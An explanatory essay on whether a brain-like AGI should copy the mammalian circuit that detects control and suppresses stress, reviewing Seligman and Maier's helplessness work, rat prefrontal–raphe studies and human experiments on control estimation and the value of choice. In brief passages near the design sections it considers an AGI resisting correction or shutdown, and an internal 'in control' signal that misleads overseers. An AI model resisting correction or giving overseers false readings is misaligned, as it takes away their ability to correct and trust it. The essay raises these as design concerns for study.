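# What a brain-like AGI would become if its detection of control were kept, weakened or removed

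## Brain-like AGI and the brain's circuit for detecting control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could learn to do almost any intellectual work a person can do. A brain-like AGI would do this using the brain's main learning and motivation algorithms, whether or not its designers also gave it human drives such as hunger or affection. Nobody has built one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written at length about how such a system might work and how it might go wrong. His way of dividing up the brain gives designers a rough list of parts to copy or leave out.

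One part a brain-like AGI might include is the circuit mammals use to detect whether their actions affect something unpleasant. If their actions do affect it, the circuit shuts down a stress response that would otherwise leave the animal fearful and passive. Nearly all the detail about this circuit comes from experiments that gave rats electric shocks, and any claim about what it would do in a machine is inference.

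### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch". In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), he uses the phrase for any system whose early outputs help the animal no more than chance would, and which becomes useful only through what it learns within one lifetime. He includes the cortex, the striatum (a large structure under the cortex that helps select actions) and the cerebellum. These and a few neighbours form the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Genes still supply a lot here, including the learning rules, the wiring plan and the learning rates, but they don't supply content, much as a programmer who sets up a neural network with random weights hasn't yet taught it anything.

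The remaining tenth, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, and it works from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The steering subsystem also sends out the reward signals that train the learning subsystem, which is why the cortex learns skills suited to its species, whether squirrel or human. Experience can change the steering subsystem too, but only in a limited way. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because a connection in the hypothalamus strengthens. Byrnes likens this to a computer program in which a counter goes up and a fixed behaviour follows.

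He offers the division as a hypothesis and says he does not know how mainstream it is. It is hard to test in infants. Anything useful they do without learning must come from the steering subsystem, but a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Others have taken up the idea, for example in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients of a machine's steering subsystem into three categories. Category A is whatever a system plausibly needs to become generally intelligent. His main example is a curiosity drive, though even that may matter only early in training, because a competent agent will seek information once it has learned that information is useful. Category B is everything else in the human steering subsystem, such as compassion, guilt, hunger and the fear of spiders. Category C is anything else a programmer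 might add, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

His argument for putting social instincts in category B can be used to test any drive. If a person can lack the drive and still be generally intelligent, general intelligence doesn't require it. Some high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack several of the usual social instincts, yet they understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans.

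Byrnes expects developers to include the category A ingredients, because nothing works without them, and many from category C, because rewarding the thing you want is the obvious way to get it. He expects category B to be absent unless someone first works out how those drives operate and then persuades developers to install them. Every brain-like AGI will therefore have control detection if it belongs in category A, but if it belongs in category B, the default machine will lack it even if nobody decides to leave it out.

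### The dogs of 1967

The research began in the 1960s, when graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs which had received shocks paired with a tone later failed to escape shock. The dogs only had to jump a low barrier, which was very easy. Two fellow students suspected that the dogs failed because they had had no control over the earlier shocks. Seligman and Maier (1967) tested this with three groups of eight dogs in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*.

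Seligman and Maier strapped each dog in the escape group into a cloth hammock, with its head between two panels, and gave it 64 shocks to the hind feet about a minute and a half apart. Each shock lasted 30 seconds unless the dog pressed either panel to end it. The yoked group went through the same procedure, but their panels did nothing, and each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average on that trial. (Later retellings, including some by Seligman and Maier, describe each yoked dog as matched to its own partner, but the 1967 experiment matched the groups only on average.) The third group received no shocks in the harness.

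A day later, all the dogs went into a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. Ten seconds after the lights dimmed, the floor delivered a shock that lasted until the dog jumped across, or for 50 seconds if it didn't.

| Group | Day before | Mean time to jump | Mean failures in 10 trials | Dogs failing 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Shock that a panel press ended | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
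| Yoked | Matching shock, no control | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | Nothing | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

A week later the six worst yoked dogs had another ten trials, and five of them never escaped. The groups were small, and the experimenters had dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to use the panel, which could have exaggerated the result. They tested one of those two in the shuttle box afterwards, and it escaped normally. The gap between six dogs and none is still hard to explain by chance, and researchers later found the same pattern many times in rats.

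Seligman and Maier explained the failure to escape as learning. The yoked dogs at first struggled like the others, but most gave up pressing after about 30 shocks, having learned that nothing they did affected when the shock stopped. An animal tries to escape because it expects trying to help, and these dogs no longer expected that, even in the shuttle box, where trying would have worked. Seligman and Maier could also rule out that the dogs had merely picked up a habit of holding still, since earlier work had produced the same failure in dogs that were under a paralysing drug during the shocks and so had no movements to learn.

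### Contingency

This explanation requires that a dog can learn that its actions are irrelevant, which the psychology of the day did not allow for. On the standard behaviourist view, an action becomes more likely when a good result closely follows it, and only the probability of the result given the action matters. But a yoked dog will sometimes happen to be pressing the panel when the shock ends. Going by that probability alone, it should conclude that pressing works.

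To find out that pressing doesn't work, the animal needs a second probability, the chance of the same result without the action. Contingency is the difference between them, as Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, set it out:

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In an invented example, a shock has a 90% chance of ending within five seconds if the dog presses and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so the contingency is 0.8. For a yoked dog, both chances might be 10%, and the contingency is then zero however often a shock happens to end just after a press. A negative contingency is also a form of control, because if pressing makes shocks last longer, the dog can shorten them by not pressing. An animal lacks control over an outcome only if the two probabilities are equal for every action available to it. The formula isn't specific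 to brains, and a program could compute it by counting how often the outcome occurs with and without each action.

### The theory turned round

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) extended the theory to cover effects on motivation, thinking and emotion, but some findings never fitted it well. The passivity usually wore off within two or three days, whereas a learned belief would be expected to last longer. Inescapable shock also disturbed sleep, appetite, aggression and social contact, and it's hard to see why a belief about escaping would cause all of these changes.

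The logic also had a gap. In the table above, the escape dogs looked just like the dogs that had received no shock. Two explanations fit this result. The more obvious one is that being unable to control the shock made the yoked dogs passive. The other is that shock by itself makes every animal more passive, and having control cancels that effect. A three-group experiment can show that control makes the difference, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

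In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman abandoned their original theory and concluded that the brain detects the presence of control rather than its absence. On this account, passivity is the unlearned default response to prolonged unpleasant events. When circumstances allow, an animal learns that it has control, and this learning inhibits the default. "Learned helplessness" is therefore something of a misnomer, a point reflected in the title of one commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021).

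The evidence for the reversal comes from studies of the brain. Signals that drive the stress response are equally strong with and without control. Switching off the prefrontal cortex during shock removes the protection that rats get from having control, but has no effect on rats without it. If the absence of control caused the harm, one would expect the opposite pattern.

### Following the signal

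Most of this work uses a rat version of the 1967 design. A rat sits in a small box with its tail sticking out of the back. When it turns a wheel with its front paws, it ends the shock to its own tail and to the tail of a yoked rat elsewhere. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) gives the fullest description of what happens next.

The shock first excites several regions that respond to threat. These include the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that is active when things go badly; the locus coeruleus, a brainstem source of the arousing chemical norepinephrine; and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which promotes anxiety. All three excite the dorsal raphe nucleus just as strongly when the rat can end the shock. The habenula is the best-documented case. According to *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit*, uncontrollable shock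 has its usual effects only if the habenula is active, but having control doesn't reduce the habenula's input to the raphe.

The dorsal raphe nucleus is a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem, roughly a third of which release serotonin. The effect of serotonin depends on where it is released. In the amygdala, which handles fear, it makes fear stronger. In the dorsal periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that produces flight, it suppresses escape. The raphe also sends serotonin to the striatum, which an animal needs to learn a new way out. Together, these effects produce a frightened rat that doesn't run and is slow to learn how to escape, even though it hasn't learned that effort is futile. Drugs that activate these serotonin cells produce the same later behaviour in rats that have had no shock.

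The raphe can also explain why the effect lasts two or three days. Its serotonin cells carry receptors that slow the cells' firing when serotonin builds up around them. Prolonged inescapable shock leaves so much serotonin there that the receptors stop responding properly. For a few days, even a mild disturbance, such as five minutes with a juvenile rat, sets off a large release of serotonin. Then the receptors recover, and the rat's behavior returns to normal. This looks much more like one of Byrnes's counters than like a belief, though that comparison is an inference from his scheme, not a finding.

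None of this requires detecting control, and the raphe seems poorly suited to detecting it. Baratta and colleagues point out that the raphe is small and lacks the sensory and motor inputs it would need to compare the paws' movements with changes in the shock. Almost all of its direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, so researchers looked for the control detector there.

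The detector is a loop through three brain regions. The prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex, connects to the dorsomedial striatum, which helps link actions to their outcomes. The mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, sends signals back to the prelimbic cortex. Neuroscientists already knew this loop from rats that press levers for food, where it supports goal-directed learning. They test for such learning by starting to deliver the food just as often when the rat doesn't press. A goal-directed rat notices that the food no longer depends on pressing and presses less, while a rat acting from habit, which relies on the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, keeps pressing.

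*Control over a stressor involves the posterior dorsal striatum* (Amat, Christianson and colleagues, 2014) found that control over shock apparently uses the same machinery as control over food. Escapable shock activated the dorsomedial striatum more than inescapable shock did, with no such difference in the habit region. So a rat can use its control over a shock without this detector taking part, because habit alone is enough to make it turn a wheel. Female rats seem to be an example. They escape as well as males do, but mainly through the habit system, and having control doesn't protect them from the stress. Almost all the other evidence for the revised account comes from males.

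The final step is stress suppression. A separate set of prelimbic cells, mixed in with those that serve the loop, sends long fibres down to the raphe. The fibres are excitatory, but most end on local neurons that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, and these neurons quiet the serotonin cells next to them. Baratta and colleagues describe the experiment that tied this pathway to control, in which researchers injected a dye into the raphe that travelled back up the fibres and marked the prelimbic cells they came from. Escapable shock then activated more of the marked cells than identical inescapable shock did. The pathway also changes with use, so an experience of control protects the animal against later shocks it can't escape.

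The least certain link is how the result of detection gets from the loop to those output cells. Single neurons from the mediodorsal thalamus reach very large numbers of cells in the layer of prelimbic cortex that contains the output cells, and artificially activating the thalamus activates the pathway to the raphe. Baratta and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive.

A rat has to learn that turning the wheel stops the shock before its brain can detect control, and Tafet and Ortiz Alonso note that shock at first activates the raphe with or without control. Shorter summaries, such as the one in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, describe the raphe's serotonin cells as active only when the stressor is uncontrollable. That is a fair description of the end of a session, but not of the beginning.

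Control reduces only some of the effects of the shock. Rats that can end the shock have a hormonal stress response as large and as long-lasting as that of rats that cannot, and their liking for sugar water falls just as much. The prefrontal cortex suppresses only the systems it connects to.

### What a designer would be choosing between

The circuit spans both of the subsystems into which Byrnes divides the brain. The prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial striatum belong to the learning subsystem, and he treats the thalamus as mostly serving the cortex. The raphe and the locus coeruleus are in the brainstem, which is part of the steering subsystem, and he puts the habenula in that subsystem too. The control detector is therefore in the learning subsystem, default passivity is in the steering subsystem, and the pathway that suppresses passivity runs between them.

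This makes the question about categories harder than it looked, because the three categories sort only ingredients of the steering subsystem. Default passivity fits category B, since evolution gave it to mammals and there is no obvious reason intelligence should need it. The detector fits none of the categories, because it shares its parts with the machinery for learning what one's actions cause. The evidence on Byrnes's own test is mixed. Rats whose prefrontal cortex isn't working still learn to turn the wheel, which suggests that the detector isn't needed, but general intelligence requires far more than learning to turn a wheel.

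In Byrnes's scheme, the steering subsystem, which includes the raphe, has no access to learned concepts such as wheels or panels. If the thalamic link works as Baratta and colleagues suspect, the raphe doesn't need them, because it receives only a general signal that some action is having an effect. In a machine, the equivalent could be a single number that the learning side computes and passes to the stress module. That is speculation, but it would make the connection easy to install, weaken or cut.

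A designer therefore has at least three things to copy, weaken or leave out: the detector, the stress-and-passivity response, and the connection that suppresses that response. A machine with the response but no detector would be very different from one with the detector but no response. How would each combination change the machine's usefulness, and would it make the machine resist less when the people responsible for it tried to correct it or shut it down?

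## Five different things that "control" can mean in an agent

A designer who sets out to remove control detection from a brain-like AGI could end up doing several quite different things. The rat circuit alone contains an estimate, a signal and an effect on stress. In everyday speech "control" also covers wanting to be in charge, and an agent might want that for its own sake or because it helps with something else. That makes five things to keep apart:

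1. **The control estimate:** how much the agent's choice of action changes what happens next.
2. **The control signal:** a message to other systems that control is present.
3. **Stress suppression:** the use of that signal to switch off stress and passivity.
4. **The drive for autonomy:** valuing choice or control for its own sake.
5. **Control as a means:** seeking control because it serves some other goal.

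The control detector does the first two jobs. An agent can easily have some of the five without the rest. A chess program, for example, works out what each of its moves would lead to, and it competes for the centre of the board because that helps it win. But it has no stress to suppress, and the act of choosing does not reward it.

### Two models and the gap between them

Contingency compares the chance of one outcome with and without one action. An agent in a changing world needs a more general measure, because what happens next also depends on the current state. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, propose that people run two predictive models in parallel: a "spectator" model that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s alone, and an "actor" model that also uses the agent's action a.

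spectator: p(s′ | s)

actor: p(s′ | s, a)

A driver needs the actor model because their hands steer the car. A passenger is better off watching the driver's hands than their own.

Both models learn in the same way. After each step, the probability of whatever just happened rises from p to p + η(1 − p), and the probabilities of the alternatives shrink from p to p(1 − η), where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The agent then checks how much more probability the actor model had given to the actual result, and keeps a running average of that advantage, Ω, with a learning rate of its own:

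Ω ← Ω + η_Ω [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s) − Ω]

If actions matter, the actor model forecasts better and Ω rises. If they don't, knowing the action adds nothing and Ω falls towards zero. A last step turns Ω into a number between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Ω − θ)))

The threshold θ is how much evidence the agent needs before it treats the situation as controllable, and β sets how sharply it switches. The agent's forecast gives weight ω to the actor model and 1 − ω to the spectator model. In the terms used above, Ω is a control estimate and ω is close to a control signal, although here the signal determines how much the agent relies on each model and is unrelated to stress.

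Ω approximates transfer entropy, H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A). H is the average uncertainty about the next state, in bits, so the formula measures how much knowing the action reduces that uncertainty. Both terms include the present state to help exclude correlations that earlier conditions explain. For example, a weather forecaster's statements reliably correlate with rain without causing it. Earlier weather explains both, so a spectator model with access to the earlier weather would predict the rain just as well without the forecast.

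### A light and a button

Suppose an agent sits in front of a button and a light, and presses the button on a random half of its turns. The table shows what each trained model predicts in three invented situations.

| What the light does | Contingency | Spectator's chance of light | Actor's chance of light (press / no press) | Uncertainty without and with the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes on with probability 0.8 after a press, 0.2 otherwise | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1 bit, 0.72 bits |
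| Comes on with probability 0.5 either way | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit, 1 bit |
| Always comes on | 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 bits, 0 bits |

Only the light that responds to the button separates the models. There the actor gives the actual result a probability of 0.68 on average and the spectator gives it 0.5, so Ω settles around 0.18. (It isn't 0.6, because Ω measures an advantage in forecasting and contingency measures a difference between two probabilities.)

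The light that always comes on is perfectly predictable but uncontrollable. An agent that judged control only by the accuracy of its actor model would find the most control where it has none. Many earlier experiments confused predictability with control, because they reduced people's control by making outcomes noisier.

The comparison also fails if the agent never varies what it does. An agent that presses every time sees the light come on 80% of the time, so both of its models predict 0.8 and the gap closes, even though the button works as well as before. If the agent never presses, both models predict 0.2 and there is again no gap. So a passive agent can't discover that it has control, however good its estimator is.

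In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (2022), Raab, Foord and colleagues give the example of a girl who always behaves well at a friend's dinner table and so can't find out whether dessert depends on it. They gave 90 people aged 8 to 25 a game in which one hidden pilot flew wherever the colour of the chosen plane dictated, while another followed a fixed route. On each turn, only one of the two planes on offer could reveal which pilot was flying. The children could tell the pilots apart to some extent, but they tried planes more or less at random. Older participants did better because they picked the revealing plane, and this improvement was associated with better working memory. Estimating control in people therefore draws on general reasoning ability, so it seems unlikely to be one small removable part.

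### Measuring the estimate in people

Ligneul and colleagues built their task so that control and predictability varied independently. Participants saw a square, a circle or a triangle and chose between two colours, and then another shape appeared. Under some rules the chosen colour determined the next shape, and under others the current shape did. The rules changed without warning and failed on 5% to 20% of turns. Participants had nothing to win or lose during exploration.

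After every six or seven turns, participants predicted which shape would follow each of the two colours. Their answers reveal their estimate of control without a direct question about it, because someone who gives two different answers believes the choice matters, while someone who gives the same answer twice believes it doesn't.

Fifty people did the task in the laboratory and another 32 did it in a brain scanner. The two-model account fitted their answers modestly better than either an actor model alone or an account that inferred control from how certain the actor model was. In the laboratory group, the two-model account correctly predicted whether someone would treat the situation as controllable 72.1% of the time, against 66.5% for the actor model alone. In the scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, followed the difference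 between the two models' errors. This resembles the rat's control detector, though the rat loop runs through a different part of the striatum.

Another 54 people received mild electric shocks before doing the shapes task. Half of them could learn to avoid the shocks by finding the right key out of six for each cue. Each person in the other half received the same shocks as a partner in the first half, but could not control them. There were no shocks during the task itself.

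The yoked group had a clearly higher threshold θ, meaning they needed more evidence before treating their choices as effective, and they relied more on the spectator model. Within that group, this tendency was stronger in people who had been more anxious beforehand. The yoked group also gave the same answer for both colours more often, which is the direct behavioural sign, but this difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. Their predictions were about as accurate as the other group's (61% against 65%, a difference that could easily be chance), so the shocks hadn't simply made them careless.

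Ligneul and colleagues interpret this as uncontrollable shock lowering estimates of control. Their design can't establish that, because every participant got shocks. Perhaps being able to avoid shocks lowered the other group's threshold, as the revised theory of helplessness would suggest. Either way, the change appeared at the step that converts evidence into a judgment about control. A designer could make the same change in a machine by raising θ, without changing the underlying estimate Ω.

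### Helplessness as a belief

An older model puts helplessness in what an agent believes before it has any evidence. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, treat it as a prior, or starting belief, about how reliably actions produce outcomes. After an agent has tried an action N times and received reward r on N(r) of them, it expects r next time with probability

P(r) = [k · B(r) + N(r)] / (k + N)

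B(r) is an initial guess that all rewards are equally likely, and k sets how slowly experience replaces that guess. An agent with a small k in effect expects an action that worked once to work again.

Suppose a slot machine can give anything from 0 to 9 points and gives 9 on the first try. An agent with k = 0.1 then expects about 8.6 points from the next pull. An agent with k = 10 expects about 4.9, barely more than it expects from a machine it has never tried. The second agent has little reason to explore, because finding a good machine wouldn't help it much. It looks unmotivated even though it likes points as much as the first agent does.

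Huys and colleagues had 17 healthy people and 15 people with major depression play slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms, with eight pulls in each. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and fairly dependable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved as though outcomes were less reliable, and the link was much stronger in the second half, when participants had high control just after a period without it. This is reminiscent of the yoked dogs. However, the samples were small, and the experiment didn't test a move from dependable machines to erratic ones.

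This prior is about predictability, which is only part of control. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that if every action is certain to give the same result, an agent has very little control, even though its actions are perfectly reliable. The light that always comes on is an example.

Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025), in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, studied something closer to contingency. Their 279 participants repeatedly chose between accepting a certain loss and paying for a chance to avoid it, by fighting a robber or repairing a factory machine. Doing nothing never avoided the loss, so the contingency equalled the chance that acting would succeed. Each robber and machine had its own hidden success rate, from about 8% to 92%. The model that best explained people's choices across the two tasks gave each person a single starting belief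 for both. In the first round of the factory task, however, a model with no learning did better. People with more hopeful starting beliefs also tended to report more positive moods, but the link was weak.

In that model, only a success or failure after acting changes the belief, so a pessimist who doesn't try stays a pessimist. The agent that never presses the button learns nothing about the light for the same reason.

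These belief-based accounts seem to conflict with Maier and Seligman's later view that passivity is an unlearned default, but the two may describe different things. The rats' passivity doesn't depend on a belief and soon wears off, whereas a pessimistic prior is part of the control estimate and could last until something contradicts it. A machine with its stress response deleted could therefore still sit idle because it expected its actions to achieve nothing.

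### What else uses the signal

In people, the brain regions involved in inferring who has control seem to differ somewhat from those involved in acting on that inference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, had 103 people make choices alongside what they took to be another player (in fact a program). Only one of the two determined the shared result at any time, and control changed hands every 20 to 30 turns. Participants correctly identified who was in control 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They picked the better option more often when they thought they were in control. In scans of 30 participants, inferring control was associated with activity in the striatum and the temporoparietal junction, a region also involved in thinking about other people. The effect of that inference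 on motivation was associated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Scans like these can show that a region's activity accompanies a computation, but not that the region is necessary for it.

The task also shows that the simplest estimators can fail, because a good result can follow an agent's action even when somebody else produced it. Participants tended to take credit for wins and disown losses. A machine working alongside human operators would have the same problem telling its own effects from theirs.

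The signal has uses unrelated to stress. Pavlovian responses are built-in reactions to a cue, such as approaching something that promises a reward, which an animal makes whether or not they help. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* reports that people's Pavlovian tendency to act was stronger when their actions had less influence over rewards. The paper's explanation is that learning the value of each action is worthwhile only when actions make a difference, and that a simpler predictor does well enough otherwise. If a machine used its control signal this way, a designer who cut the signal to change how the machine handles stress would also change how it chooses actions in calm conditions.

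### Paying to choose

None of this implies that an agent likes having control. To test whether people like it, experimenters have to offer them a choice that brings no extra reward. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, let people either pick one of two images themselves or take an image the computer picked. When the best available image was equally rewarding either way, 58 people opted to choose for themselves 64% of the time. They still preferred to choose when one of their two images always brought a reward and the other never did, even though choosing could only lose them rewards, and occasionally did.

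Another group of 36 people became indifferent only when the computer's image paid off about 88% of the time, against 75% for their own best image. The same group had earlier played a version in which every image paid off 75% of the time, so that nothing they did affected their chance of reward. They still chose the free route 69% of the time. Here the contingency between choice and reward was zero and people went on wanting the choice, which is the clearest reason to treat the drive for autonomy and the control estimate as separate things. (They did still control which image appeared. When the computer began swapping up to 30% of their picks, the preference dropped by about five percentage points, too little to rule out chance.)

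One limitation is that the participants' pay didn't rise with each reward they collected, so giving up rewards cost them little. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) put more money at stake in *The intrinsic value of choice*. Fifty people chose between pairs of shapes to win £10, or to avoid losing £10. The winning shape was random, so nobody could expect to choose correctly more than half the time. They could hand each decision to a computer program whose success rate and fee they knew. Delegating had the higher expected payoff on half the trials, but people did it on fewer than 30%.

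On average, participants delegated readily only when the program's expected result was £3.15 better than their own in the winning task, and £4.18 better in the losing task. Overconfidence explains some of this gap, since they put their own accuracy at 57%, but after correcting for it the gap was still £2.50 and £3.53. They could also judge fairly accurately how often they had delegated well, so they seem to have known they were giving up money. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an earlier quiz experiment in which people gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on their own answers instead of a partner's.

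The evidence from animals is similar but less consistent. Munuera and colleagues list studies that found a preference for choice in rats, pigeons and monkeys. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes monkeys that preferred to set the order of their own tasks, even when the alternative was the same order they had last chosen. However, no monkey showed this preference in the first rounds of testing.

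*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* argues that there is as much evidence of people finding choice undesirable as there is of them finding it desirable, and that people who feel ineffective will give up their choice to a coercive leader in return for economic security. If so, the drive for autonomy depends partly on the control estimate, even though the two are different.

The difference is easy to write into a learning program. Munuera and colleagues could explain most participants' preference by adding a fixed bonus to any reward that followed a free choice, and a designer could include or omit that bonus without changing the actor and spectator models. The source of the human bonus is less clear. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may come to enjoy choosing because choice and reward so often go together. On that account, people first value control as a means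 and later for itself, and a machine that learned in a similar way might acquire the same drive without a designer adding it.

### The versions to compare

Designers could change a copied circuit in three main ways. They could remove the detector but leave the stress-and-passivity response, remove both, or keep both and weaken the whole circuit. Removing the dedicated detector may not eliminate the control estimate, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions for other reasons already has most of what it needs to rebuild one.

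None of these changes directly alters how much the agent wants control. The designer chooses the drive for autonomy separately, and how useful control is as a means depends on the agent's goals and surroundings. The changes could still have an indirect effect, since an agent that never registers control may stop looking for it.

| Version | Control estimate | Control signal | Stress suppression | Drive for autonomy | Control as a means |
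|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | Working | Working | Working | Not touched | Not touched |
| Detector removed, stress response kept | Dedicated version gone, though general learning may rebuild it | Gone | Never triggered, so stress and passivity persist | Not touched directly | Not touched directly |
| Detector and stress response both removed | Dedicated version gone, though general learning may rebuild it | Gone | Nothing left to suppress | Not touched directly | Not touched directly |
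| Circuit weakened | Intact or less accurate, depending on where the designer intervenes | Weaker, or needs more evidence | Partial or late | Not touched directly | Not touched directly |

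## Keeping the circuit intact

The simplest design is a faithful copy of the whole circuit. It would calm a machine during a bad episode and also have lasting effects, because an animal that has controlled something unpleasant reacts differently to later events it can't control. Seligman and Maier saw this in dogs in 1967 and called it immunization. Dogs that learned to end shocks before a session of shocks they couldn't end still learned to escape normally afterwards.

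### Protection that outlasts the shock

*Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) describes a nine-day experiment with male rats. On the first day, some rats received 100 tail shocks that they could end by turning a wheel. Their yoked partners received the same shocks but could not end them, and a third group stayed in their cages. A week later, the rats were placed in a plastic tube and given 100 shocks they could not end. The next day, they had to cross a shuttle box and return to switch off a shock.

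Most of the rats that spent the first day in their cages failed to escape. Rats that had control escaped about as well as rats that had never been shocked. The yoked rats did no better than the cage group, so familiarity with shock can't explain why the rats with control did better.

Amat and colleagues also found the difference in the brain when they measured serotonin in separate groups of rats during the second round of shocks. Inescapable shock normally raises serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus to two to five times its usual level, according to Costanza-Chavez's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Controllable stress facilitates increased effort in social and nonsocial tasks*. When a rat has control, serotonin rises in the same way at first but drops nearly to normal within about 40 minutes. Rats that had control a week earlier showed only this smaller response to the inescapable shocks, even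 though they now had no control. Maier and Watkins (2010), in *Role of the medial prefrontal cortex in coping and resilience*, describe such rats as responding as if the later stressor were controllable.

The protection also extends to very different stressors. In *Behavioral control over shock blocks behavioral and neurochemical effects* (Amat, Aleksejev and colleagues, 2009), the second stressor was social defeat, in which a more aggressive rat subdues the subject. Defeat normally activates the raphe and impairs later escape much as inescapable shock does, but control over shock a week earlier prevented both effects. The two experiences took place on different floors with different experimenters, so they shared few cues.

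The protection that control gives can also last a long time. In *Short- and Long-Term Consequences of Stressor Controllability in Adolescent Rats* (Kubala, Christianson and colleagues, 2012), rats that could control their first shocks at 35 days old, in adolescence, were still protected from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults.

The protection that control gives has limits. Baratta and colleagues report that an experience of control reduces learned fears and helps them fade, but doesn't reduce freezing at the smell of a predator, a response the prefrontal cortex doesn't regulate. The standard procedure doesn't immunize female rats, but control does protect them if a drug first shifts their learning from the habit system to the goal-directed one. So how an animal learns to control a stressor matters, as well as whether it does.

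### Storing the experience

To find out when the prefrontal cortex is needed, Amat's group injected one of two drugs into it at different stages of the 2006 experiment. Muscimol temporarily silences cells. Anisomycin blocks the production of new protein, which brains generally need to form lasting memories.

| When the rats got the drug | Muscimol | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controllable shocks | Protection lost | Protection lost |
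| Just after the controllable shocks | Protection kept | Protection reduced |
| Before the inescapable shocks a week later | Protection lost | Protection kept |
| Before the final escape test | Protection kept | Not tested |

Neither drug stopped the rats from learning to turn the wheel. The muscimol results show that the prefrontal cortex has to be working both when the rat experiences control and when it later meets a stressor it can't control. Anisomycin had an effect only when given around the first session, which suggests that experiencing control physically changes the prefrontal cortex in a way the brain can use a week later. Anisomycin has other effects, including depressing neural activity, but if it had worked simply by silencing the cells, it should have produced the same pattern as muscimol. Each group had only about eight rats.

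The stored change seems to affect the connection between the prefrontal cortex and the raphe. Inescapable shock doesn't normally activate the prefrontal cells that quiet the raphe, but Baratta and colleagues found that it does activate them in rats that had control over shock a week earlier. In a machine, the equivalent might be a connection strength that rises with each experience of control. If so, a designer could inspect it, cap it or set it by hand, none of which is practical in a rat.

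### A false signal works as well as a true one

If the prefrontal signal provides the protection, it should work even when it falsely indicates control. In *Activation of the Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex During an Uncontrollable Stressor*, Amat, Paul and colleagues (2008) tested this by injecting picrotoxin, a drug that excites cells by blocking inhibition, into the prefrontal cortex of rats before giving them inescapable shocks. The rats had no serotonin surge, escaped normally in the shuttle box, and didn't show the usual exaggerated fear.

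The treatment also protected them against the effects of later inescapable shock. Activating the prefrontal cortex without shock did not provide this protection, so the lasting change requires the signal and the stressor together.

In the reverse case, a rat with a silenced prefrontal cortex has real control but no signal, and gets no protection. So actual control is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. Ketamine's effect is further evidence that it isn't necessary. Amat, Dolzani and colleagues (2016), in *Previous Ketamine Produces an Enduring Blockade of Neurochemical and Behavioral Effects*, found that a dose given up to two weeks before inescapable shock protects rats that have never experienced control.

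*Medial prefrontal cortical activation modulates the impact of controllable and uncontrollable stressor* (Christianson, Thompson and colleagues, 2009) describes the forced activation as giving rats an illusion of control. That may go too far, because the experiments show only that the stress system received the signal, not what the rats expected their actions to achieve. The drug changed the control signal, but it may not have changed the control estimate.

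A copied circuit would have the same weakness. Its stress module would act on the detector's signal without being able to check it. A designer could send a permanent "in control" signal to keep a machine calm, and a bug or an odd training history could produce the same signal by accident. Either way, an overseer couldn't tell from a low stress reading whether the machine was in control of anything.

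### People who feel in control

Two recent human studies looked at felt control, and both offer some support for the idea that it matters separately from the real thing.

In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) gave 130 adults repeated shocks to the hand along with bursts of noise, while another 38 did the task without either. Fifty of the 130 could stop the shocks by learning which key went with each shape on a screen. For the other 80, the keys did nothing, and their shocks lasted as long on average as the first group's. Everyone rated their sense of control five times.

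People's sense of control often didn't match the control they had. Of the 80 people without control, 38 reported a moderate or rising sense of it, while eight of the 50 people with control felt little throughout. People who felt little control also reported more helplessness, even after adjusting for whether they actually had it, and the pattern of felt control accounted for about 22% of the variation in helplessness. But each person gave both ratings at the same moments, so the two may partly measure a single feeling. The group that felt little control also had shocks that lasted about a quarter of a second longer per trial.

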